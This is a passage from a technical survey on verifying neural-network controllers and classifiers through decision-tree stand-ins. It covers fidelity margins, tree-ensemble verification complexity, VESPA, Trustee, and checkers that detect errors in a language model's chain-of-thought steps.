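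Comparing a network with a tree should be simpler than comparing two networks, because the tree's answer is constant inside each leaf. For each leaf, an engineer can use an ordinary proof tool to check whether the network gives the same answer throughout that leaf's box. The emergency-brake tree would need three such proofs. The network's threshold will rarely be at exactly 30 metres, so some of the proofs will fail in a thin strip along the boundary. The engineer can exclude the strip, prove agreement everywhere else, and check that the safety property holds in the strip whichever action the network takes.

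Proving that the tree agrees with the network is unnecessary for a property of a single decision, since the proof tool could have checked that property on the network directly. It could save work for a property that covers many steps, because the engineer would prove agreement once and then use the tree to analyse all 40 steps of a Pong rally.

The drone networks would be harder to handle this way because they are recurrent, so they carry memory from one step to the next. The tree's features capture only part of that memory. If two situations have the same features but different memories, the network may act differently in each, and then no tree that uses only those features can match it in both.

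When the set of inputs is small, a program can check all of them. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this for a language model about the size of GPT-2 on the task of choosing a single or double closing quotation mark. After replacing some of the model's attention heads with short programs, Somani proved that the part of the model responsible for the task gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, but a solver found a counterexample outside the set. The proof applies to the modified model, not the original.

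When a proof relies on a stand-in, Somani requires the stand-in to match the original on every input the proof covers. The drone study does not establish such a match.

### Adding a measured margin

If nobody can prove a limit on the disagreement, engineers can measure one and allow for it. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, did this for controllers that work from camera images. Their stand-in replaces the camera instead of the controller. It is a network that draws the image the camera would produce for a given physical state, such as the position and angle of a pole. Their method has four steps:

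1. A proof tool computes all the states that the system could reach in 20 steps if the stand-in supplied the images.
2. The researchers run the system from random starts, once with the real camera and once with the stand-in, and record the greatest distance between the two paths for each start.
3. They sort these distances and choose one that a new random start will stay within at least 95% of the time. With 60 starts, this would be the 58th smallest.
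4. They enlarge the final set of reachable states by this margin and check that it still lies inside the goal.

Steps 2 and 3 use a statistical technique called conformal prediction. Each distance covers a whole run, which avoids multiplying an error rate by the number of steps. That multiplication made the $H\varepsilon$ limit useless.

The table shows how much the margin reduces what the method can verify. The researchers divided the starting states into small cells and counted how many of the truly successful cells the method could verify.

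| Task | Margin | Verified without the margin | Verified with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |
| Cart-pole | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |

In cart-pole, the pole must be within 12 degrees of upright after 20 steps. A margin of 0.093 radians is about 5.3 degrees, so the proof tool has to show that the pole stays within 6.7 degrees when the stand-in supplies the images. In some starts, the pole already leans 6.9 degrees. Geng and colleagues attribute the large margin to the task, in which small errors grow quickly.

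The guarantee applies to a randomly chosen start, so up to 5% of starts may exceed the margin, and those could be the dangerous ones. Another version of the paper claims guarantees only for the system with the stand-in and leaves the transfer to the real system for future work.

An overlapping team, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), had already applied the idea to the controller in *Bridging Dimensions*. They distilled image-based controllers into small networks that use the physical state, and measured the margin in the same way. They also compared sampling alone with a method that combined sampling and proofs about several stand-ins, using the same simulated runs for both. The results help answer the objection that simulation makes the proof unnecessary.

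| Task | Safe regions verified by sampling alone | With stand-ins and a margin on the path | With stand-ins and a margin on each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 66% | 79% | 41% |
| Mountain car | 47% | 72% | 27% |
| Cart-pole | 67% | 75% | 72% |

A proof about a stand-in can add something to simulation, at least when the margin covers the whole path. In mountain car, about 2% of the regions that the path method declared safe were actually unsafe, within the 5% it allows. The researchers acknowledge that relying on sampling "downgrades the exhaustive guarantees of formal verification".

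Neither team used trees, but the same measurements would work for them. The margin might be wide, however, because a tree chooses from a fixed list of actions, and a single different choice can send a drone to the other side of an obstacle.

### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

Changing the network can also narrow the gap. In the drone study, trees had 97.9% fidelity to networks that chose from 128 fixed messages, but 86.3% and 84.7% to two kinds of network whose messages were lists of continuous numbers. All three kinds of network did about equally well on the task.

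An earlier method makes ease of imitation part of the training. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, called it tree regularisation. They trained a network to minimise

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{average path length}$$

To find the path length, a program fits a tree to the network's current answers and calculates the average number of tests the tree needs per example. A larger $\lambda$ pushes training toward networks that a smaller tree can imitate. The path length doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, so ordinary training can't reduce it directly. The researchers therefore trained a second small network to estimate the path length from the weights, and used that second network's gradients.

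They tested the method on artificial data, 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 53,236 patients with HIV and the TIMIT speech recordings. For a given tree size, networks trained with it usually predicted better than networks trained with standard penalties or trees trained alone. The table gives the trees' fidelity on test examples.

| Data | What the network predicts | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
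| Artificial | A yes-or-no signal | 88% |
| Sepsis | Death in hospital | 81% |
| Sepsis | Death within 90 days | 88% |
| Sepsis | Need for mechanical ventilation | 90% |
| Sepsis | Vasopressor treatment, median | 92% |
| Sepsis | Vasopressor treatment, maximum | 93% |
| HIV | Low count of CD4 immune cells | 84% |
| HIV | Success of the therapy | 88% |
| HIV | Death | 93% |
| HIV | Poor adherence to medication | 90% |
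| HIV | Onset of AIDS | 93% |
| Speech | Whether a sound is a stop, such as "b" | 85% |

The trees were useful to read. A sepsis specialist noticed that one tree predicted a high risk of death for some young patients without organ failure and a low risk for some with it. This led to hypotheses about information missing from the data.

Fidelity of 81% to 93% is far too low to carry a proof over from the tree to the network, even though the researchers had trained the networks to be easy to imitate. The training penalty rewards short decision paths and doesn't directly punish disagreement between the two models. High fidelity can also be misleading when an outcome is rare. If a network predicts death for 7% of patients, a tree that never predicts death agrees with it 93% of the time but misses every patient the network flags. A penalty meant for verification would have to punish disagreement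 in dangerous cases, and someone would still have to prove that no such disagreement remained.

### Agreement on the states that matter

A proof about a tree also holds for the network if the two agree everywhere, and Chang and colleagues' exact conversion produces such a tree for small controllers. But agreement on fewer states can be enough. Suppose a proof tool has found a set $R$ that contains every state the tree-controlled system can reach from the permitted starts, and no unsafe states. If the network chooses the same action as the tree throughout $R$, it follows exactly the same paths, because each shared action leads to the same next state, which is also in $R$. The safety proof then holds for the network even if it disagrees with the tree outside $R$.

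Even disagreements inside $R$ can be acceptable. The engineer can check whether the *network's* action, from every state in $R$, leads to another state in $R$. If it does, the system never leaves the safe set, however often the two models disagree. The drone that goes up first instead of right first would pass this check, provided both routes stay inside $R$. The tree then only helps find $R$, and the final proof is about the network.

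For a small network with a few inputs, a proof tool could do this one-step check. When the number of states is finite, a program can run the network in each of them. Farooq and Iqbal mention tools, including COOL-MC, that build a probabilistic model by querying the network itself, so there is no tree and no fidelity gap. They say these tools work only for single agents.

The drones move on a finite grid, and the model of each pair has about 160,000 reachable states. Running the networks once for each state of all ten pairs would be easy, at 1.6 million runs, but it wouldn't give a worst-case bound. Each network's action also depends on messages from the other three drones and on its memory of earlier steps, so the bound would have to cover every combination of messages and memories that could occur in those states.

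## Whether trees are easier to verify, and how far that scales

Replacing a network with a tree, or verifying a tree in the network's place, saves effort only if the tree is easier to verify. A single tree is nearly always easier to verify when it makes a single decision. The advantage shrinks when a model adds up the outputs of many trees or when a tree controls a system over many steps.

### Checking one tree

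A decision tree with two features first tests whether $x_1$ is at most 5. If it is, the tree outputs "yes" when $x_2$ is above 3. Otherwise, it outputs "yes" only when $x_2$ is above 8. The output for the input (6, 5) is therefore "no". How far can both features shift before the output changes?

| Leaf's box | Answer | Change needed in $x_1$ | Change needed in $x_2$ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
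| $x_1\le5$, $x_2\le3$ | no | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1\le5$, $x_2>3$ | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1>5$, $x_2\le8$ | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1>5$, $x_2>8$ | yes | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Only the two "yes" leaves matter, and the nearer one is 1 away, so the answer stays "no" as long as each feature changes by less than 1. Bastani and colleagues used this calculation for Atari Pong. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a program can do the calculation in a single pass through the tree, so a tree with twice as many nodes takes about twice as long. A computer could easily handle even the million-leaf tree for 20-bit parity.

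### Questions that are easy for trees and hard for networks

Robustness is only one of the questions an engineer might ask about a model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) works out how hard several such questions are to answer for models with yes-or-no features. It compares free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees by letting separate branches rejoin, with linear models, which check a weighted sum of the features against a threshold, and with ReLU networks.

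| Question about a given input | Decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ features change the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features settle the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do any $k$ or fewer features settle the answer? | NP-complete | polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
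| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Proving that a logical formula has no solution is a coNP problem, and counting its solutions is a #P problem. No known method for either is fast in every case.

The second question is the closest to a safety proof. An engineer might fix "obstacle near" and "speed high" and ask whether the answer is "brake" whatever the other features are. The third question is hard even for an ordinary decision tree. A program can quickly find a set from which no feature can be removed, as in Amir and colleagues' example with digits, but a different set may be smaller. The last question is easier for a tree than for a linear model, so trees don't always fall between linear models and networks in difficulty.

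These results support the common belief that trees are easier to analyse than networks, but Barceló and colleagues measure difficulty relative to the size of the model. They don't compare a tree with a network that computes the same function. For the parity of 100 bits, the exact tree is so much larger than the network that reading the whole tree even once is infeasible.

### Why adding trees makes the problem hard

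*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) uses an example similar to this one to explain why checking the trees in an ensemble separately is not enough. Suppose three trees vote, and each tests the same feature once. The first votes "yes" above 10, the second up to 12, and the third up to 17. The feature is 11 and may change by up to 2. Lowering it to 10 flips the first vote and raising it above 12 flips the second, but no value flips both. The majority therefore stays "yes" across the allowed range, even though two of the three trees are not robust.

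In general, a program has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree, and discard those whose boxes don't overlap. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are about $2\times10^{90}$ combinations, as many as there are on-off patterns for 300 ReLU units.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can verify every tree ensemble unless P = NP. The proof starts with a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or not B or C" and turns each clause into a tree with four leaves, which is trivial to check on its own. The tree adds 1 to the ensemble's total if its clause is true and subtracts the number of clauses in the formula if it is false. With 13 clauses, the total is 13 when every clause is true and at most $12-13=-1$ otherwise. Finding an input with a positive total therefore means finding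 values that make the whole formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

The number of features matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues proved that for $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, the time for an exact check grows no faster than the smaller of

$$n^K\quad\text{and}\quad(2Kn)^d$$

For 25 trees with 32 leaves each, $n^K$ is about $4\times10^{37}$, but the other limit is only 2.6 million with two features and $6.6\times10^{12}$ with four. The improvement is possible because a group of boxes shares a common region whenever every pair in the group overlaps. A program can therefore add one tree at a time and keep only the combinations that still overlap.

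Chen and colleagues compute only a bound when the inputs have hundreds of features. They put the trees into small groups, find the highest total each group can reach, and add up these totals. If the sum is too low to change the answer, the ensemble is robust at that input. They tested the method on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with 200 boosted trees they had trained to be robust. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an exact method, and proved that 78% of the test images keep their correct label when every pixel may change by up to 0.2.

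### Proof tools for ensembles

*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE, an exact verification tool. VoTE works through the trees in order and abandons a combination of leaves as soon as their boxes no longer overlap. The paper tests it on models that use six features to predict whether two moving vehicles will collide. The table gives the time to check 3,000 test cases, with each feature allowed to change by 0.05. A case counts as robust if no such change leads to a wrong answer.

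| Ensemble | Accuracy | Robust cases | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting, 20 trees, depth 5 | 93.4% | 44.5% | 1 second |
| Boosting, 25 trees, depth 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 9 minutes |
| Random forest, 20 trees, depth 10 | 90.4% | 48.9% | 56 seconds |
| Random forest, 25 trees, depth 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 42 minutes |
| The same forest, trained on noisy data | 93.7% | 32.7% | 15 hours |

The small boosted ensemble is more accurate than the small forest and takes far less time to verify. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also finds that boosted trees seem easier to verify than random forests, and that verification time grows exponentially with model size. But a model that is easy to verify isn't necessarily safe, since all five ensembles in the table failed the robustness check on more than half of the cases. Kantchelian and colleagues likewise found that tree ensembles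 were the most fragile of the models they compared on digits, which included a deep network.

VoTE scaled poorly to images. On MNIST, which has 784 features, it could list every region with a constant output for four trees of depth 10, but it had not finished with five trees after 72 hours. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani narrowed the robustness test by allowing changes only within a 5-by-5-pixel window, which they moved across the image. VoTE took less than a second to prove an easier property, that a forest's predicted probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, because bounding each tree separately was enough.

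*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a later tool designed to find the highest output an ensemble can produce under given conditions. It extends the most promising combination of leaves first and keeps an upper and a lower bound on that maximum, which move closer together as it runs. These bounds are usable even if Veritas runs out of time. For example, if an output above 10 would be dangerous, the engineer can stop once the upper bound falls to 9, because this proves that the output cannot exceed 10 under those conditions.

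Devos and colleagues generated 2,160 problems for each of four datasets, with ensembles of 25 to 500 trees. With 30 seconds per problem, their method, Veritas, found the exact answer three to five times as often as Chen and colleagues' method. Veritas can also check properties of two inputs at once, such as whether changing only a person's sex could change a prediction.

Verification is now fast enough to be routine for small tables. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) describes checks on models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. An SMT solver took less than a second per specification for XGBoost models. In one case, it took 0.19 seconds to find a counterexample that 1.6 billion evaluations on a regular grid had missed. Explainable boosting machines took longer because they required a larger set of formulas.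 So the most accurate readable models on TabArena are not necessarily the easiest to verify.

Many of these results concern robustness around particular test inputs. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, point out that proving robustness around one input guarantees nothing about a slightly different input that could have been in the test set. Their example is a tree that is robust on 70% of one test set and 40% of another very similar one. Proving a property for whole regions of inputs avoids this problem, but the number of regions to consider grows exponentially with the number of trees.

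### Training ensembles to be easy to verify

In the three-tree voting example, the thresholds at 10 and 12 were close enough that a change of up to 2 could reach either. Calzavara and colleagues (2023) train ensembles that avoid this by requiring thresholds on the same feature in *different* trees to be more than $2k$ apart, where $k$ is the most each feature may change. The range from $x-k$ to $x+k$ then contains thresholds from at most one tree, so changing one feature can affect at most one vote.

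A program can then check each tree separately and combine the results. If every feature may change by up to $k$ at once, an attacker can flip a vote of 101 trees only if at least 51 of them can individually be made to give the wrong answer. The check takes time nearly proportional to the total number of nodes.

Choosing a suitable subset of trees from an existing forest is NP-hard, and in practice almost any two trees in an ordinary forest broke the rule. The training program therefore picks trees greedily and moves their thresholds apart.

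The researchers compared 101 trees of this kind with an ordinary forest of the same size on the task of telling the digits 2 and 6 apart. Their verifier took 129 seconds and 0.03 gigabytes of memory for the whole test set. SILVA, an established tool, took 14,448 seconds and 64 gigabytes for the ordinary forest, and failed on 190 images. Both ensembles were 99% accurate, and the new one was more robust. The loss of accuracy was larger on other tasks. At the largest changes tested, accuracy fell from 98% to 88% on malware and from 94% to 85% on spam.

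The rule also limits how large the changes can be. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can use it when $k=0.015$, and at most two when $k=0.25$. The method therefore suits small disturbances around a known input and is of little help with a property that covers a wide range of states.

### Why control is harder than a single prediction

In control, a proof has to cover how the policy and its environment interact over time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that methods that check one step at a time cannot account for long-term effects.

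For example, a cart on a line might follow a policy that moves it 2.5 units to the right if its position is below 0, and 2 units to the left otherwise. The cart starts anywhere between −1 and 1. After one step it is either between 1.5 and 2.5 or between −2 and −1, so the set of possible positions has split in two. After another step, the two pieces run from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5. The first contains the threshold at 0, so it splits again, leaving three pieces to track.

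A tree with $L$ leaves can split every piece into as many as $L$ pieces at each step. A tree with three leaves could therefore produce as many as $3^{40}$, or about $10^{19}$, pieces after 40 steps. Many of these possible pieces are empty, but the number of nonempty ones still tends to grow.

Using a tree removes the need to approximate the policy, but approximating the system's motion can still introduce errors. Suppose a cart's position and speed can each be anything from 0 to 1, and each step adds the speed to the position. The new position is between 0 and 2, but a new position of 0 with a speed of 1 is impossible, because the cart would have had to start at −1. The smallest box around the new states includes that combination anyway, and has twice the area of the true set. Over many steps, such errors can make a safe system look unsafe. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*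 (2026) says that early tools for network controllers often had this problem.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) notes that computing the exact set of reachable states is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches. No algorithm can compute this set exactly in every case, so any tool must sometimes approximate it, whether the controller is a tree or a network.

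### How VESPA verifies and retrains a tree

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, present the most thorough recent test of tree verification in control. Their method verifies a tree policy and uses any failures to retrain it. In cart-pole, the cart must stay within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright for 200 steps. The method works as follows:

1. Put all the permitted starting states in one box. In cart-pole, each of the four state variables starts within 0.05 of zero.
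2. Intersect the box with every leaf of the tree. Each resulting piece has a single action.
3. Calculate where that action takes each piece, and enclose the result in a new box.
4. Delete duplicates and any box that lies inside another with the same action. The program never merges boxes into a larger one, since that would add states the system can't reach.
5. Check whether any box extends into the unsafe region. If not, repeat from step 2 until step 200.
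6. If a box does, trace it back ten steps to find where the trouble began. Retrain the tree with half of the episodes starting there and the rest starting normally, then verify it again.

The trees came mostly from SYMPOL, which trains trees directly. A safe verdict from VESPA is a proof that the tree is safe, even with rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. An unsafe verdict can be a false alarm, because the boxes may contain states the system never reaches.

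For mountain car, König and colleagues used zonotopes instead of boxes. Zonotopes are symmetric shapes that can have slanted sides, so when the motion is linear, they can capture the link between position and speed exactly. But cutting a zonotope along a tree's threshold usually leaves a shape that isn't a zonotope, so the program has to approximate it.

### High returns without a proof

König and colleagues first checked six cart-pole policies, three new VIPER trees and three from SYMPOL, all with returns of at least 490 out of 500. All six passed for the first ten steps, the length of Bastani and colleagues' 2018 proof. None passed for 200 steps, and one had a proof for only 27.

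Some of the failures were real. One VIPER tree let the pole fall or the cart leave the track from 12 of 100 million random starts. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of including such a start. The researchers trained 21 VIPER trees in all, of widely varying quality, and found actual failures within 200 steps for 20 of them. These failures don't refute the 2018 proof, which was about a different tree, but that proof covers only a fifth of a second, since cart-pole runs at 50 steps per second.

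Retraining helped, but not enough for a full proof. The researchers did 48 retraining runs, starting from 24 SYMPOL trees. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the same verifier but started every training episode normally.

| Cart-pole, average of 48 runs | Before retraining | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
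| Return | 496 | 423 | 477 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from further training and from keeping only the trees that verified at least as well as before. The counterexamples made progress much faster, and the table may understate their full benefit because the researchers counted only the steps already proved when the verifier ran out of memory. This happened in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and in 26 of the runs without them.

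The fall in return is serious. In cart-pole, the return is the number of steps before failure, up to 500, so the average episode became 73 steps shorter even as the proofs became longer. König and colleagues think the return fell because retraining episodes stopped at step 200, while the return counts steps up to 500.

False alarms probably shortened the proofs too. In a single step, the boxes are typically too large by at most 0.02% of their width, but the errors build up. The researchers took the part of the starting box that led to a violation and cut it into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step where the violation had occurred.

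Verification went much better on mountain car, where the property is that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps. None of the 12 original trees had a full proof. After retraining with counterexamples, 53 of 60 runs ended in a proof for every permitted start, compared with 46 of 60 after retraining without them. The average return rose from 84 to 92 in both cases. False alarms were rare, since 98.6% of the groups of starts that the verifier could not prove contained a real failure. Earlier proofs for this task, including one for a network controller, covered only 15% to 30% of the starting positions.

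### What happens in larger systems

Mountain car is easier partly because it has only two state variables and the car always starts at rest. The starting states therefore form a line, and König and colleagues divided it into 16,384 pieces and verified each one separately. Dividing each of cart-pole's four variables into as many pieces would produce about $7\times10^{16}$ boxes.

A program that runs out of memory on four variables and a tree with at most seven levels is unlikely to handle a walking robot. VIPER's tree for half-cheetah has nearly 4,900 leaves, and the robot has many more state variables than a cart with a pole. Checking one decision by that tree would still be quick, but proving that the robot never falls would require tracking a rapidly growing number of boxes through much more complicated physics. Network verification tools have already settled control problems with two to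 six state variables, so it isn't clear that trees have much of an advantage where proofs over many steps are feasible.

A proof doesn't always have to follow every step. If all the states reachable at some point lie within a set the program has already checked, the system is safe forever. Bastani and colleagues' Toy Pong proof worked similarly. König and colleagues mention a method that groups states by the conditions they satisfy and uses Veritas to build a set of states reachable in any number of steps. Such methods may extend verification further, but someone has to find a suitable set or conditions for each system.

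When researchers can't prove how a controller will behave, they sometimes use simulation instead. Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026), in *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, trained trees that output their next ten intended actions, and used a physics model to predict where those actions would lead. They call this robustness verification, but it tests one predicted path at a time and proves nothing about other states. In a version of lunar lander with strong wind, the method correctly predicted 15 of 17 crashes, but also predicted a crash in 29 of 79 successful landings.

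## Whether a simple checker works on a new task or in a new field

Engineers can reuse the method for building a simple checker, the features it tests, or the fitted checker with its thresholds unchanged. A manufacturer that moves from cars to lorries could keep distance and speed as features and fit a new tree to the lorry's braking network. The car tree's 30-metre threshold would be wrong because a loaded lorry takes longer to stop. For a network that reads X-rays, engineers could reuse only the method.

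There is fairly good evidence that the recipe for building a simple checker transfers to a new task or field. The evidence is mixed for the features the checker uses, and mostly negative for checkers that have already been fitted. The results from Soundrarajan and colleagues' two 5G agents don't change these conclusions, because both agents manage the same kind of mobile network.

### Trees for video streaming and data centres

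*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied VIPER's method, previously used on games, to internet traffic. Meng, Wang and colleagues tested their program, Metis, on Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of an online video, and on AuTO, which schedules data flows in a data centre.

The researchers had to change little. Some of AuTO's outputs are numbers instead of choices from a list, so the leaves of its tree hold numbers. The researchers pruned Pensieve's tree from as many as 1,000 leaves to 200. The pruned tree came within 0.6% of the network's score for viewing quality, and AuTO's trees lost less than 2%. These losses are small compared with the networks' gains over earlier methods, which were about 14% for Pensieve and up to 48% for AuTO.

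The method doesn't always work this well. Lu and colleagues' distilled tree earned only about half the network's reward on a 5G testbed, and Wu and colleagues' trees for patients with sepsis or HIV had a fidelity of 81% to 93%. Engineers can apply the method to almost any task, but they have to measure the tree's performance and fidelity each time.

A tree that copies a network well also copies its faults. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice is always the 2,850-kilobit version of the video. The Pensieve network chose it 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between a lower quality and a higher one. The tree did the same, so comparing the two would not have revealed the fault. Meng and colleagues found it by noticing that Pensieve rarely chose two of its six quality levels. They added more examples of those two levels to the tree's training data, and the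 new tree scored about 1% higher than the network on average.

Meng and colleagues also used a fitted tree slightly outside its training. AuTO's network took 62 milliseconds per decision, too long for any but the longest flows. The tree was about 27 times faster, so the researchers also let it schedule medium-length flows, which its training had not included. Average completion times improved by 1.5% and 4.4% on two sets of traffic. This is a modest form of transfer, because the tree was doing the same job in the same data centre, and the medium flows had previously received no individual scheduling. Meng and colleagues say their trees' ability to generalise still needs investigation.

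### Why the features rarely carry over

The decision trees for Pensieve and AuTO share no features, even though both control internet traffic. Pensieve's tree tests the previous picture quality, the recent download speed and how much video is waiting to play. AuTO's inputs are the addresses, sizes and priorities of data flows.

Some tasks have no suitable list of features for a decision tree. RouteNet, a network for planning routes, takes a map of links as input and produces paths of different lengths, so Meng and colleagues did not use a tree. They instead searched for the pairings of path and link that matter most, giving each a weight between 0 and 1. An operator can use the weights to understand or adjust a route, but they are not a second model that could flag bad routes.

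Meng and colleagues accept that trees cannot faithfully capture networks with memory, such as some intrusion detectors. Hand-designed features can help, as they did in Farooq and Iqbal's work on drones, but engineers have to design new ones for each field.

### Shortcuts that trees can expose

A tree can also help engineers find out whether the *deep* model will work on new data. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, developed Trustee for this purpose. It works on any kind of model, including classifiers that have no rewards, so it can't use VIPER's weights. It replaces them with the following steps:

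1. Record the model's answers on its own training data.
2. Fit a tree to a random part of these data, find held-out examples where the tree disagrees with the model, and add them to the data with the model's answers. Repeat this several times.
3. Keep the tree with the highest fidelity and prune it to the $k$ branches that cover the most examples.
4. Run the whole procedure several times and choose the tree that agrees most often with the others.

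For classifiers, Jacobs and colleagues measure fidelity with an F1 score rather than the share of matching answers. For an attack detector, F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the tree's "attack" answers that match the model's, and the share of the model's "attack" answers that the tree reproduces. A tree that never answers "attack" scores zero, however rare attacks are. An unpruned tree can have thousands of nodes, so the user chooses $k$ to limit its size. A small $k$ lowers fidelity, but the pruned tree can still show how the model makes most of its decisions.

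Suppose every attack in a set of recordings came from one laboratory computer and all the harmless traffic came from others. A deep detector could score almost perfectly on held-out recordings by recognising that computer. A decision tree imitating the detector would need only one rule to separate nearly all the attacks from the rest. A security expert reading the tree would see that the rule has nothing to do with attacks, and that the detector would miss an attack from any other computer. Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal this, because the test data contain the same shortcut.

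Jacobs and colleagues report finding published security models that relied on shortcuts or misleading correlations, or did poorly on unfamiliar data. The applications listed in Trustee's online documentation include Pensieve and a network that detects VPN traffic. When the top of a tree looks suspicious, the user can remove the most important feature, retrain the deep model and extract another tree.

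An expert has to interpret the tree that Trustee produces. If the tree uses very few features, the model may rely on a shortcut, or the task may just be easy. Finding a shortcut proves that the model is untrustworthy, but the model may still be unsafe if none is found.

Trustee also seems to work for a different team with different models, though still within network security. Kumar and Thing (2024) applied it to deep intrusion detectors using two attack datasets. They combined it with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

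### Finding errors in a language model's reasoning

Language models provide a more direct test of whether a fitted checker transfers, since the same model can do many different tasks. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a checker to detect wrong steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model. The checker uses measurements of the model's internal computation instead of the text:

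1. The researchers replace part of each layer with a transcoder. This substitute gives roughly the same output as the original but uses only a few active features at a time, many of which have a recognisable meaning.
2. For each reasoning step, a program draws a graph of how the input words and active features influenced the output.
3. The program keeps the most influential parts of the graph and summarises them in numbers, such as how many features are active in each layer, how strongly they are active, how densely they connect and how confident the model is in its output.
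4. Boosted trees use these numbers to classify the step as correct or incorrect.

The three tasks are evaluating true-or-false expressions, evaluating arithmetic expressions, and solving the school maths problems in the GSM8K dataset. The table gives the AUC for ranking wrong steps above correct ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Checker | True-or-false expressions | Arithmetic | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
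| Trained on true-or-false expressions | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Trained on arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| Trained on school maths | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Trained on all three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best other method in the study | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

The features transfer much better than the fitted checker. Boosted trees using the same features beat the other methods on all three tasks when they are trained on examples from the task being tested. When the checker is trained on one task and tested on another, it beats the best other method in only one of six cases (trained on arithmetic, tested on true-or-false expressions) and does worse than chance in two. Its AUC is only 0.570 when it is trained on arithmetic expressions and tested on school maths, even though school maths also consists largely of arithmetic.

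Training the checker on all three tasks restores most of its performance, but this doesn't show that it would work on a fourth task, because the training data include the task it is tested on. On true-or-false expressions, adding the other tasks makes the checker considerably worse.

An example from Zhao and colleagues may help explain why errors look different from task to task. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The checker flagged the step, and the researchers traced the mistake to a strongly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, Llama did the calculation correctly. This mistake has no counterpart in a true-or-false expression. Differences in labelling may also explain some of the loss, since a program labelled the steps in the two artificial tasks, while a larger language model judged the school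 maths with partial human review.

Even on a task it was trained on, the checker raises too many false alarms for routine use. When set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, it also flags 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two tasks. Only 0.2% of the steps in the true-or-false task are wrong, so about one alarm in 400 would mark a wrong step. When the arithmetic checker is used on school maths, it flags 94% of the correct steps, which is only slightly better than flagging 95% of all steps at random.

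Also, only the checker's last stage is simple. Zhao and colleagues say the whole method takes too much computation for practical use, and a different language model would need its own transcoders.

A linear probe needs much less computation, since it only takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, without transcoders or graphs. Zhao and colleagues trained one on the average activations during each step, and its AUC was only 0.53 to 0.56 on the task it was trained for, where chance is 0.5. A small neural network with the same inputs did about as well, so neither had much skill to transfer to a new task. But averaging over a whole step may hide the moment when an error occurs, so these results don't rule out better probes.

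### Learning small sets of executable checks

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, take a different approach in which the checker is a set of one to six short Python functions. Each function tests one property of an answer, such as whether a program is complete or whether the final answer contradicts an earlier one. A language model writes the functions, and a search improves them using answers already labelled right or wrong:

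1. The language model writes up to three initial sets of checks.
2. The program scores each set and picks the most promising one.
3. The language model examines right answers that the set rejected and wrong answers that it accepted, and diagnoses the causes.
4. The language model writes up to three revised sets, and the program returns to step 2.

After 20 rounds, the program returns the set that best predicts the labels. To choose which set to revise, it uses the score

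$$\text{F1}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T)}{1+t}}-\beta m+\gamma b$$

Here $T$ is the number of revisions so far, $t$ is how many of them started from this set, and $m$ is the number of functions in it. The value of $b$ is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. The square root favours sets that few revisions have started from, and the next term penalises large sets. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tune $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for each task.

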